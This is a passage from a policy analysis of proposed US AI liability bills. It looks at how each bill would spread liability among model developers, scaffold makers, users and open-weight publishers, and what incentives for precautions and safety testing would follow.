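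The institute's product bill spreads liability more widely, but dividing it by causal share could leave some parties with too little liability to justify precautions. Suppose courts assign each of the four parties a quarter of every loss, and only the user can't pay. If the developer bears the user's quarter as well as its own, its precaution saves it $10,000, so it invests in that precaution. The scaffold maker doesn't invest, because its precaution would save it only $5,000. Courts could correct this by using the bill's other factors to give careful companies much smaller shares.

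It also makes the developer partly responsible for the approval step. Courts would ask whether the model supported suitable controls, such as approval of each action, and whether people could realistically use them. A feature that floods users with requests until they approve everything wouldn't defeat a claim. This addresses a problem the economic model left out, though the scaffold maker would still decide whether to turn the controls on.

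The bill would both help and hurt a small scaffold maker. The developer could no longer shift its liability to the scaffold maker by contract, but a victim could demand the whole award from the scaffold maker if the developer couldn't pay. Because the institute objects to pushing liability onto small companies, it might have protected them here, as it did in its catastrophe bill, or copied the European option of waiving claims against small suppliers.

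Under the AI LEAD Act, a scaffold maker that counted only as a deployer could leave the case whenever the developer was solvent. This is bad for safety because ordinary carelessness about permissions wouldn't make the scaffold maker liable under the bill. The incentive to set permissions carefully would have to come from state negligence law. However, a change that only reduces risk doesn't count as a substantial modification under the bill, so a scaffold maker could add an approval step without taking on a developer's liability.

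The hacking bill would encourage developers to contain their tests and limit what agents can reach. Avoiding measurement of its models' hacking ability in order to deny knowing about it would be unlikely to protect a developer, because the bill includes the words "should have known". The RISE Act would encourage disclosure, but a protected developer would save nothing in damages by making its model safer. Its professional customers might demand a safer model if they could tell which models were safer.

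The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. That would help past victims, but it couldn't change how careful anyone had been before the Act became law.

### Open-weight publishers

A company that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw the copies other people have downloaded, watch how they use the model, or stop them from retraining it. A liability rule can therefore only affect the decisions the company makes before release.

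Unlike the European directive, the AI LEAD Act has no exemption for free software supplied outside commercial activity. A publisher would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if it had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated the change. The institute's product bill has a similar exception, which does not cover routine retraining or any modification that the developer should have known the release would enable. People often retrain open models to remove their refusals, so a publisher could hardly claim not to have anticipated it.

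The institute's catastrophe bill makes the publisher of a model liable for any reasonably foreseeable disaster that the model, or one someone else derived from it, causes within five years of release. This gives the publisher a strong reason to test for dangerous abilities first, and perhaps not to publish at all. The bill's general rule on strict liability has no time limit, so a court would have to decide whether the five-year clause protects a publisher from liability for later disasters.

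The hacking bill could be the most worrying of these texts for a publisher, because it adds criminal penalties. If users can remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon, a prosecutor might argue that those safeguards were never reasonable. The publisher would reply that it can't control what strangers do. A workable rule would have to specify how hard the safeguards must be to remove, or which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish.

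Overseas publishers are harder to influence. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive court papers, but their assets abroad would still be hard to seize. The stand-in rule would put pressure on the businesses that use their models. If a model had a 2% chance each year of causing a $1,000,000 loss that its publisher should pay for, a business using it would face an expected cost of $20,000 a year. The business might then choose a paid model from a solvent American company, even if the free model was slightly safer.
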